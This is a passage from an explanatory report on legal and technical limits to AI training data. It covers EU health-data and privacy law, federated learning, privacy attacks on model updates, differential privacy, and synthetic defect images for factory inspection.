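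By the same reasoning, the hospital has to treat the coded scans as personal data and inform patients of who will receive them. The same scans may be anonymous for a developer that has no other patient records and no access to the key. If the developer also runs a clinic that treated some of the same patients, it could use a network like Packhäuser's to match their X-rays, and the GDPR would probably apply to the developer too. Whether a dataset counts as personal data can therefore change when a company buys another or passes the files on. Deleting HIPAA's 18 identifiers makes identification harder but does not guarantee that a dataset is anonymous in the EU.

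### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that will let developers apply to a public body instead of negotiating with every hospital. It entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on reusing most health data apply only from 26 March 2029. Those for genetic data and some other categories follow in March 2031. The procedure will work as follows:

1. The developer finds suitable datasets in a public catalogue and applies to a national health data access body for a permit. Training and testing AI for health care is a permitted purpose, while advertising and setting insurance premiums are not.
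2. The access body decides within three months, which it can extend by another three.
3. The hospitals have three months to deliver the data, again with a possible extension.
4. The access body normally has two months to prepare the data. It provides anonymous data if they are enough for the purpose and pseudonymised data if the developer can justify needing them.
5. The developer works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can export results but no personal data.

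If everyone takes the full time allowed, with no extensions, the developer waits eight months after submitting a complete application. During error analysis, it may then find that it also needs the model of each X-ray machine, and will have to request a change to the permit. Data-centric development relies on getting different data after each round of errors, but a permit fixes most of the data in advance.

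The developer also has to convince the access body that a trained model leaving the environment does not contain personal data, which is difficult because neural networks can memorise examples. The regulation forbids developers from trying to re-identify patients. The access body deletes the data within six months of the permit's expiry, so a developer that wants to compare a later model on the same test set needs a permit that lasts long enough.

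Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may override this for certain public purposes. Suppose one group makes up 10% of patients, and 30% of its members opt out, compared with 3% of everyone else. The group's share of the data falls to 7.4%, and the test set loses 30% of the group's cases. Nobody can then use the data to check whether the patients who left differ from those who stayed.

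### Using ethnic origin to detect bias

To find out whether a model misses more cases in one ethnic group, a hospital has to know its patients' ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects as strictly as health data. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by a regulation adopted on 8 July 2026, allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias. Before that, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. Many AI medical devices are high-risk systems.

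Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, such as a hospital that uses a high-risk system, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reason that harmful bias can also result from a deployer's actions or arise in systems outside the high-risk category. For these newly included users, the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone has to show that using the data is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

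- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits prevent re-use, and the user applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the user documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
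- (e) The user deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The user's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (d) is a serious limitation for rare diseases. If each of 50 hospitals has two patients from a minority with the disease, none can measure the miss rate for that group, and the condition seems to stop them from pooling the records under Article 4a. Condition (e) makes it hard to repeat the same test after the next software update. Both conditions protect patients from having a sensitive list circulate for years, but they also reduce the evidence about the groups the article is meant to protect.

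Article 4a also does not allow developers to train on special-category data for other purposes. The GDPR still applies, and the scans themselves still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems outside the high-risk category. It is also of little use if the hospital never recorded ethnic origin. The AI Act's separate duties on data quality concern assurance.

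### The proposal to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. As of December 2026, they are still not law. Two of the changes concerned AI training. Article 88c would have allowed companies to develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest. Article 9(2)(k) would have added an exception for special-category data that appear in training data incidentally.

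The EU's member states at first rejected Article 88c in the Council's compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still recommended both articles and criticised the member states' changes.

The Council then reversed its position and restored the legal basis, as Article 88bis, in the text it agreed on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies would not need consent, but people could object. Health data could remain in training data only if they got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

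This would change little for the hospital's X-rays, because collecting 73,000 chest X-rays is not incidental. A developer would still need consent, the research exception or another existing ground. A new Article 25a on pseudonymised data could matter more. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them, but they would count as personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. Companies that process data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

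Commentators disagree about how much protection Article 88bis leaves people. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically put companies' interests above people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping the test that weighs the company's interest against the person's. Under that reading, it mostly confirms what many developers already do on an uncertain legal basis.

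*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany was hardly voting for stricter privacy, since weeks earlier it had proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

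The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. Its two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October. Ströbele Romero reports that one of them, Marina Kaljurand, rejects compromises on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla, wants deregulation. A developer planning a hospital project now has to base the plan on the existing GDPR.

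### What factories can share

Photographs of castings usually contain no personal data, so a foundry can collect and label them without asking anyone. It can also legally share them, and the limits on doing so are mainly commercial. In both the EU and the US, trade secret law encourages secrecy by protecting information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. A foundry that publishes pictures of its defects loses this protection, but it can show them to a developer under a confidentiality agreement.

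Sometimes the maker of a machine holds the data the factory needs. Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. If the foundry's inspection machine sends readings to its maker, the foundry can demand the readily available data for free and have them sent to an AI developer. The maker can insist on measures to protect its trade secrets, and in exceptional cases may refuse to share the data if serious economic damage is highly likely even with those measures. The foundry and the developer may not use the data to build a competing machine.

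The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not conclusions the manufacturer's software derives from them. The foundry may therefore receive measurements without the defect labels and have to label them itself. It also gets no access to other foundries' data, so the Data Act does little to supply examples of defects that are rare everywhere. The package that would amend the GDPR would also change the Data Act. Cornelißen reports that Germany's main complaint about the Council's text is its weak protection of trade secrets.

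For military and some dual-use products, sharing images may be a crime. US rules on arms exports treat photographs as technical data if they contain information needed to make or repair a defence article. Sending such photographs to a labelling company abroad can count as an export, and so can showing them to a foreign employee inside the United States. EU controls on dual-use technology also cover electronic transmission. A maker of jet engine parts may therefore be limited to labellers who have the right nationality or are covered by an export licence, even though few people can recognise the defects.

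Cameras over a production line can record workers' faces, hands or name badges, and these images are personal data under the GDPR. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis for recording them because employees may not feel free to refuse. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff. It is usually easiest to aim the camera or crop its view so that it records only the part.

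Labels can also be personal data. To calculate kappa, a team has to record which inspector gave which label, and that record shows who misses the most defects. The factory can replace names with codes and promise not to use the record for discipline, which may also make inspectors more honest about their doubts. The European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposed GDPR changes would weaken employees' data rights, according to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

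### Is privacy law the main obstacle?

Many researchers blame privacy law for slow access to health data. Ness (2007), in *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, surveyed 1,527 US epidemiologists. About 68% said the rule had made research much more difficult, and only about a quarter thought it had improved participants' privacy. The survey is old, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It also didn't compare HIPAA with other obstacles, so it can't establish whether the rule was researchers' biggest problem.

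Surveys with a wider choice of answers produce different results. For *Data Sharing by Scientists*, Tenopir and colleagues (2011) asked 1,329 scientists why they did not make their data available. The most common reasons were lack of time (54%) and lack of funding (40%). Only 24% said they had no right to publish the data. But few of these scientists worked in medicine, and legal limits matter less for measurements of soil or birds. In *A systematic review of barriers to data sharing in public health*, van Panhuis and colleagues (2014) found 20 barriers of six kinds: technical, motivational, economic, political, legal and ethical. The review doesn't establish which kind causes the most delay.

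Papers offer opinions about waiting times for data more often than they measure them. Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *The road to hell is paved with good intentions*, describe their attempt to link national datasets on children and adults with congenital heart disease in the UK. They received the data two and a half years after starting the set-up. They blame repeated requests for the same information in different formats, unclear procedures, and data holders without enough staff to process requests. The law did not forbid the project, but many of the forms they had to complete existed because of privacy law. One project can't show what delay is typical, and a team that writes about its delay has probably waited longer than most.

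Large public collections of X-rays suggest that hospitals can share patient data legally. The NIH published its collection under US law, and a hospital in Spain released more than 160,000 X-rays in the PadChest collection while the GDPR was in force. Other hospitals could in principle do the same, but most don't have a research team with the money to clean and document the files. A hospital that releases data takes the blame if somebody identifies a patient, and GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer builds a good model with the data, most of the benefit goes to others. A hospital lawyer therefore has good reason to refuse a request that is probably legal.

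Poor records can also make privacy rules harder to follow. HHS warns that when only a few employees know what an abbreviation means, a hospital may delete harmless information or overlook identifying details. Labelling can also be expensive, even when the law allows it. If three radiologists each spend a minute on every one of the 73,000 X-rays, they need 3,650 hours in total, or about two years of one person's full-time work.

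Delays get worse when a project needs many hospitals. If each of 50 hospitals has a 90% chance of delivering its data within a year, the chance that all of them do is about 0.5%. The developer can expect data from about 45 and may start with those, but the missing hospitals could be the ones with the oldest machines or the fewest staff. A model tested only at the others may seem to perform better than it would across all 50.

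The evidence is too thin to rank the causes with confidence, but privacy law seems to slow access more often through procedures and fear of mistakes than through outright bans. If so, a broader legal basis such as Article 88bis would help hospitals less than standard contracts, common formats and paid staff to handle requests. The European Health Data Space will test this better after March 2029, because it keeps strict privacy rules but sets deadlines for decisions and delivery. If waiting times then fall well below Taylor and colleagues' two and a half years, much of the delay was administrative.

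## Can a model learn from data that may not be moved or inspected?

Data-centric AI depends on people looking at examples. Someone correcting the labels on images of scratched pills has to open those images, but when images show patients, privacy law restricts who may do that. A hospital may let a model learn from its X-rays but refuse to let an outside engineer see them. Federated learning and differential privacy make this possible, but they also make bad labels harder to find. Federated learning trains one model across several sites while each keeps its own records, and differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person.

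### Federated learning, round by round

In the usual set-up, a central server coordinates the hospitals:

1. The server sends every hospital a copy of the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time, such as one pass through the data.
3. The hospitals send back the new values of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
4. The server averages these values and sends out the result for the next round.

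The most common method, federated averaging, gives larger hospitals more weight:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is a parameter's value after training at the first hospital, n₁ is the number of records there, K is the number of hospitals and n is the total number of records. If three hospitals with 500, 300 and 200 records return 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for some parameter, its new value is 0.60.

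Averaging also blends the sites' labelling rules. Suppose two factories train a model with a single parameter, the length at which a scratch counts as a defect. One has 900 images labelled with a 2 mm cut-off, and the other has 100 labelled with a 3 mm cut-off. Averaging weighted by image count gives the shared model a cut-off of 2.1 mm, which neither factory uses. Neither can inspect the other's labels to find out why.

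### Results from hospitals

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes what was then the largest federated study. Its model outlines glioblastoma, a brain tumour that affects about 3 people in 100,000, on MRI scans. The study included 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Six of those sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training, and another 16 contributed only through a public collection of 231 cases. The remaining 49 sites did the federated training and held back a fifth of their cases for testing.

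The researchers started from a model trained on the public cases. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The public model scored 0.62 on the tumour core, the part that surgeons target. Federated training raised this score by 33% on held-back cases at the participating sites and by 27% at the six outside sites. According to the project's preprint, *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (2022), training took 73 rounds, with no meaningful change after round 42.

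Adding hospitals did not always improve the model. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, did about as well as the final one on cases from outside the federation. So did a combination of four models that the largest hospitals had trained separately, each starting from the public model. The study therefore shows that hospitals can greatly improve on a model trained on 231 public cases without pooling their records, but it is weaker evidence that they needed dozens of partners to do so.

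Small hospitals probably have the most to gain from federated learning. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict deaths. Federated training raised the AUC of a small neural network by an average of 0.06 over training at each hospital alone, and most of the clear gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 with a random forest, but its test set was a fifth of those patients, about 17, and the confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. One hospital's neural network got worse by 0.09, and for most hospitals the interval included zero.

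*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* compares federated training with pooling the same records, which neither of the studies above did. It uses data from 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Federated models performed nearly as well as pooled ones when predicting deaths, tuberculosis and certain cancers. Their gain over local models varied with a site's size and with how much the sites differed, and further training on local data often helped.

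Running a federation takes a lot of organisation. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a review, describes experiments on melanoma images that took several days, partly because hospitals' computers differed in speed and a slow site can hold up each round. Hospitals must also trust code that someone else wrote. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a feasibility study, each site prepared its own data, and the sites had to approve an algorithm before it could run.

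Ten competing pharmaceutical companies also used the method in the MELLODDY project, from 2019 to 2022, to train shared models on their separate records of how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Two foundries would find this harder, because their castings may have little in common. With only two participants, each can also subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's parameters. The average is also weighted by how many images each has, which could reveal how many defects a rival has collected.

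### Bad labels at one site

Labelling quality varies between sites because annotators' expertise varies (*Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity*, 2026). Pati and colleagues gave every hospital a detailed labelling guide with examples of common errors and held interactive training sessions, but one hospital, Site 48, still outlined tumours wrongly.

During training, the organisers could correct only errors large enough to move the overall score. Site 48 had 46 patients, 0.7% of the total, so even a complete failure there would have lowered the average by less than 1%. They found the problem at Site 48 after training, when they looked for sites where the shared model scored unusually low. The site then shared a small sample of its data, which contained wrong outlines.

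Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to such errors because the shared model kept improving. But the site with the errors had only 0.7% of the patients, which makes this a weak test, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without the bad labels. If a hospital with a third of the data had made the same mistakes, averaging would have brought them into the model that every site uses.

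A low score can also have several causes, including wrong labels, an old scanner and unusual patients. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) examines whether a model's loss (how badly its predictions fit the labels) and its uncertainty can help to tell them apart. A wrong label on a clear image should produce high loss but low uncertainty, whereas a blurred image should produce high uncertainty.

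*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) compares methods on medical images with real labelling errors, such as disputed outlines, missing structures and confused labels. It reports that these errors occur both alone and in combination, so a method designed for one kind may not be enough. Some methods correct suspicious labels or leave them out of training, and others give less weight to sites whose labels look unreliable or adapt the shared model to each site. Reducing a site's weight is risky if its labels look unreliable only because its patients are unusual, since the model then learns less about the kinds of patients that are already rare in its training data.

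Hospitals can do some of the checking themselves. A hospital that contributes 1% of the data can run confident learning on its own records with the shared model. Because that model was trained mostly on other hospitals' labels, its predictions are more likely to differ from labels that reflect a local habit. The hospital's radiologists then review the flagged images. The organisers can also ask every hospital to label the same 50 public X-rays and calculate kappa between sites. At a minute per image, this takes 50 hospitals about 42 hours in total and exposes no patient data. This exercise does not test labels that someone else assigned years ago, and neither check finds an error that all the hospitals share.

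### What updates can reveal

A model's parameters can contain enough information to reconstruct a patient record. Training changes a model according to its gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. For a single image, the gradient for each weight is an error term times the pixel's value, and the gradient for the constant is the error term alone. If the gradients for three weights are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.18 and the gradient for the constant is 0.20, dividing each weight's gradient by 0.20 gives the exact pixel values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9.

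With a batch of images and many layers, this division no longer works directly. An attacker can instead start with a random image, calculate the gradient it produces and adjust the image until its gradient matches the hospital's. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes servers that follow the rules but try to recover data from malicious servers that alter the model to make it leak more.

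In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by servers that follow the training protocol. They judged that such a server is unlikely to reconstruct images from a modern, well-configured network, even when an update is based on a single image. Their result does not cover malicious servers, patient records in tables, or attackers who already have a good model of what the images look like. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software.

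In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model's parameters might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues report that the authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that projects assess the risks properly.

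Secure aggregation uses encryption to let the server calculate the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. This also prevents the server from noticing that one hospital's updates look odd. Each hospital can still report the shared model's score on its own test cases, but there is less evidence for identifying a site like Site 48.

### Training with differential privacy

Secure aggregation protects the updates but not the finished model, which may still reveal something about a patient. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that the result would have been nearly as likely without that patient's record. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a randomised procedure M must satisfy

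Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% if ε is 1, and to at most 99.97% if ε is 8.

Private training adds two steps to the normal procedure, clipping and noise:

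1. Pick a random batch of images and calculate a separate gradient for each.
2. Shorten (clip) any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no image can change the model by more than that.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the model, and add this step's privacy loss to the running total.
5. Stop before the total exceeds ε.

The noise added to each update can be much larger than the gradient itself. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a network with 4.9 million parameters on batches of about 128 images. If the noise added to the sum of the gradients had a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the noise in one update would be about 17 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction each time and mostly cancels out over the run's roughly 180,000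 updates.

### Why small datasets lose more accuracy

The cost of privacy is easiest to see in a single statistic. Suppose a hospital publishes the share of patients who have a condition, which is truly 10%. One patient can change the share by at most 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so the noise that privacy requires shrinks as 1/n. Ordinary sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, for a common method with ε at 1:

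| Patients | Sampling error | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.014 |

The privacy noise hardly matters with 10,000 patients, but with 10 it is larger than the sampling error. Training on fewer images also requires more noise. For the same ε and number of updates, the noise in each update is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so a hospital with 2,000 images has to add about 100 times as much noise as a group with 200,000.

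*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three datasets. The first two columns below use a score that is 0% for random guesses and 100% for perfect predictions. The last two are Dice scores for outlining the liver and its tumours.

| ε | 1.3 million scans | 10,015 skin photographs | 131 CT scans, liver | 131 CT scans, tumour |
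|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| A billion or more | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

At an ε of 8, the model trained on 1.3 million scans kept 96% of its score, and the skin photograph model kept 73%. The tumour score fell by nearly 90%. Dataset size explains only part of the difference, since the liver and tumour results come from the same 131 scans. Tumours are also small and hard to outline, even without noise.

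The small datasets also got less protection. Against the most powerful attacker imaginable, an ε of 8 guarantees that no more than 0.04% of the 1.3 million scans and 18% of the 131 CT scans can be reconstructed.

A privacy budget of a billion guarantees nothing in theory, but the tiny amount of noise blocked every reconstruction in tests by Ziller and colleagues, even by a malicious server that recovered all the images when there was no noise. They therefore call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, although they warn that future attacks may do better. Adding the noise seems a sensible precaution, since it did not significantly reduce accuracy on the small datasets. But a hospital that uses it should not tell patients that their privacy is mathematically guaranteed.

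Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found smaller losses. On chest X-rays, with 153,502 images for training, the average AUC was 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at an ε of 7.9 and 83.1% at an ε of 0.29. They also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on only 975 CT scans and found no significant loss at an ε of 8. The model trained without differential privacy was almost perfect at this task, so the signal was probably strong enough to learn despite the added noise.

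Their chest X-ray model also benefited from pretraining on the public MIMIC-CXR collection. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares networks that start with random weights with networks pretrained on everyday photographs or chest X-rays. It concludes that the content of the pretraining images affects the trade-off more than how the network learns from them. Ziller and colleagues consider pretraining on medical images unacceptable because the model could leak those images instead, so they trained all their models from scratch. The 2026 study includes a model whose pretraining on chest X-rays was itself differentially private, which may address this concern.

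The stated privacy budget may also apply to each image rather than each patient. The chest X-ray collection had 193,311 images of 45,016 people, or about four each. For a patient with four images, the standard bound on ε is four times as high, about 32 instead of 7.9. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) uses PadChest, which has 110,525 frontal images of 67,205 patients, or fewer than two each, so the difference would be smaller on average.

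### Small groups of patients

Clipping can hurt unusual patients most. If the limit is 1.5, an ordinary image with a gradient of that length keeps its full influence, but an unusual one with a gradient of 15 loses 90% of its influence. A rare group also has fewer images to outweigh the noise. In earlier experiments on everyday images, differential privacy widened the gap between common and rare groups.

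Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found little of this in their chest X-rays. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet they had the best results, and their advantage over other patients grew with stronger privacy. The researchers suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read. Across diagnoses, the loss of accuracy was unrelated to the number of examples (a correlation of 0.06) and was greatest for diagnoses that were already hard. On the pancreatic scans, however, older patients began to be disadvantaged at an ε of about 1 or less.

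This is reassuring for large collections and moderate privacy budgets, but less so for rare diseases. None of the eight findings in the X-ray study was a rare disease, and its main measure of fairness was the difference in accuracy between groups, which can hide a difference in miss rates. A hospital with 20 patients from a minority would still have to compare that group's miss rate with and without privacy protection, but with so few patients it could detect only a large change.

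### Memorised patients

A model can store details of its training examples even if nobody intercepts an update. Small medical datasets make this more likely. A network with 4.9 million parameters has about 32 parameters per image when trained on 153,502 images, but about 5,000 per image when trained on 975. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that attacks to extract training data work better on models trained with less data, and that most AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 cases. Random forests have a similar weakness because a branch of a deep decision tree can describe a single patient, although Wichmann and colleagues suggest that sending whole trees reduces the risk of exposure.

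The easiest attack is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Membership can reveal a diagnosis, as in the glioblastoma project, where everyone had a brain tumour. Ziller and colleagues object that an attacker who already has a patient's scan learns little more from such a test. The objection is weaker for tabular data, because an employer might know someone's age and blood pressure but not the diagnosis.

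Reconstruction is more serious because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. A reconstructed image has no name on it, but the earlier X-ray matching experiment showed that someone with another image of the same patient may be able to identify them. A head MRI is easier to identify because an attacker can turn it into a picture of the face and compare it with public photographs. In the glioblastoma project, hospitals removed everything except the brain from each scan before training.

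### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and a hospital that buys it may have to check that the developer trained it lawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of obtaining personal data from its parameters or through queries is insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

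Regulators judge each model separately. They may expect less testing of a model that only a hospital's employees can use than of one anybody can download. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The test leaves much open to interpretation. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, the opinion contains "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times, so national regulators will probably apply it differently. Hamburg's regulator had argued months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. The opinion also predates the *EDPS v SRB* judgment on coded data.

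Differential privacy suits the requirement to protect every person, because its guarantee holds for even the most unusual patient. But "insignificant" does not correspond to any particular ε. A developer with 131 scans may have to choose between an ε so small that the model is useless and one so large that a regulator could reject it.

### Inspecting the records in a secure room

A secure room, which can be a locked office or one of the European Health Data Space's secure processing environments, lets approved analysts open the records but not take them out. If 50 hospitals each contribute two cases of a rare disease, one radiologist can look at all 100 in under two hours and see that some hospitals label faint shadows as disease and others don't. In a federation, each hospital's staff can't make this comparison because they see only their own two cases.

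The room also has drawbacks. The hospitals have to agree to copy their records into it, and hospitals on six continents are unlikely to agree on a single room. One breach could expose all 100 patients. A model trained there can still memorise patients' records, so differential privacy may be useful in the room too.

A team that only wants to measure a model's performance may not need to move or inspect any records. Each hospital can report how many cases it had and how many the model missed, and adding up these counts gives the same miss rate as pooling the records. This might even help with the minority patients whose data Article 4a of the AI Act seems to keep apart, although a count of one or two can identify somebody. The result also depends on how accurately each hospital labels its cases.

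For most projects, the best arrangement is probably to use federated training on the bulk of the records and share a smaller sample that experts can examine together. Pati and colleagues did something similar. They gathered data from 332 of the 590 patients at the outside sites in one place for testing, and they could see what was wrong with Site 48's labels only after it shared a few scans.

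## Can synthetic data replace missing records and defects?

A foundry with three photographs of a defect, or a hospital that can't share its scans, can also use synthetic data, which are examples made by a computer. They are quick to make. For a study of injuries, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, typically needed four hours with dummies and make-up to get 8 to 16 usable photographs. Each image generator they ran themselves made at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. But extra images help only if they add information that the real ones lack, and whether they do depends on how developers make them.

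### Three sources of artificial examples

The simplest method is augmentation, which makes altered copies of real images by flipping, rotating or brightening them. It adds the developer's knowledge that these changes don't affect the label. Flipping and rotating 30 photographs of cracks can give 240 images, but they still show only 30 cracks. The developer can also be wrong about which changes leave the label correct. For example, if a team enlarges a photograph of an acceptable 2.2 mm scratch by 25%, the scratch now measures 2.75 mm. That exceeds the factory's 2.5 mm limit, so the label "sound" is no longer correct.

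Physical simulation starts from a digital model of the object and the camera or scanner. An engineer can place a pore of a chosen size inside a digital casting and calculate its X-ray image. The new information comes from physics and measurements of real materials, so a simulator can show pores in sizes and positions that nobody has photographed. The label is also certain, because the engineer put the pore there. AuntMinnie's *FDA analysis affirms use of computational models in imaging trials* describes VICTRE, a simulated trial that compared two kinds of mammography on 3,000 digital breasts. But anything a simulator's builders leave out, such as dust or an unusual tissue, is missing from every image.

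A generative model learns from real images and produces new ones that resemble them. If it learns only from 30 photographs of cracks, its output depends entirely on those photographs and on random numbers, so it can't contain more information about the factory's cracks than the photographs did. If 2% of cracks are branched, a set of 30 photographs has a 55% chance of including no branched crack, and 10,000 images generated from such a set are unlikely to show a realistic one.

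Most recent generators add outside information by starting from a pretrained model. *REDiff-AD* (2026) warns that such models do not directly capture the fine detail of a particular product's defects. A written description can't supply their exact colour and texture either.

### From a mask to a finished defect

Many defect generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. An inpainting model does this only inside a marked area, called a mask, and matches the result to its surroundings.

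Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DefectFill*, adapt a pretrained inpainting model to each type of defect, using about seven real examples with masks. They train it to reproduce the defect inside its mask and to rebuild the whole object after random boxes hide parts of it, so that the defect fits the object. They also tie a made-up word to the defect's location. The generator then works as follows:

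1. The user chooses a photograph of a good part, such as an undamaged hazelnut, and a mask showing where the crack should go.
2. The program compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers and starts from random noise.
3. It removes the noise in 50 steps, with the made-up word as its prompt. At each step it restores everything outside the mask from the good photograph, so only the masked area changes.
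4. It converts the grid back into a picture.
5. It makes eight versions and keeps the one whose masked area differs most from the good photograph. This removes cases in which the model filled the mask with undamaged hazelnut.
6. It stores the mask with the picture as a label for the defective pixels.

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each defect type and trained a standard network on them to identify the type. On real photographs from the MVTec AD benchmark, the network was right about 95% of the time, averaged over nine products. When trained on images from an earlier diffusion generator, it was right about 76% of the time.

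These figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers made the training images using the masks of the same real defects they later used for testing, so the network trained on damage with the same shapes and positions, though never on the test defects themselves. They also compared their method only with other generators, not with altered copies of the seven or so real examples.

The method is weaker on faults that affect a whole object, such as misalignment. *OSAGEN* (2026) also notes that many generators choose a mask without reference to the object in the picture, so they could place a defect where it would never occur. *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026), which is aimed at new products, uses a similar procedure to add learned defects to pictures of good parts. A factory could then avoid waiting for the first failures, if the new product fails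 in the same ways as the old one.

### A trial on electric shavers

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026), which its authors call a work in progress, tests an image generator called DualAnoDiff on printing defects from Philips electric shavers. They trained it on 50 real images: 10 of fingerprints, 10 of smudges and 30 of interrupted prints. DualAnoDiff generates the whole picture and the isolated defect together, so the user doesn't have to draw a mask.

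The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the type of defect. They started with 10 real images of fingerprints, 10 of smudges and 15 of interrupted prints, and added generated images to reach 50, 100 or 500 per type. They tested the classifiers on 24 real images, eight of each type.

| Training images per type | Correct, Bayesian classifier | Correct, ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|
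| 50 | 16 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
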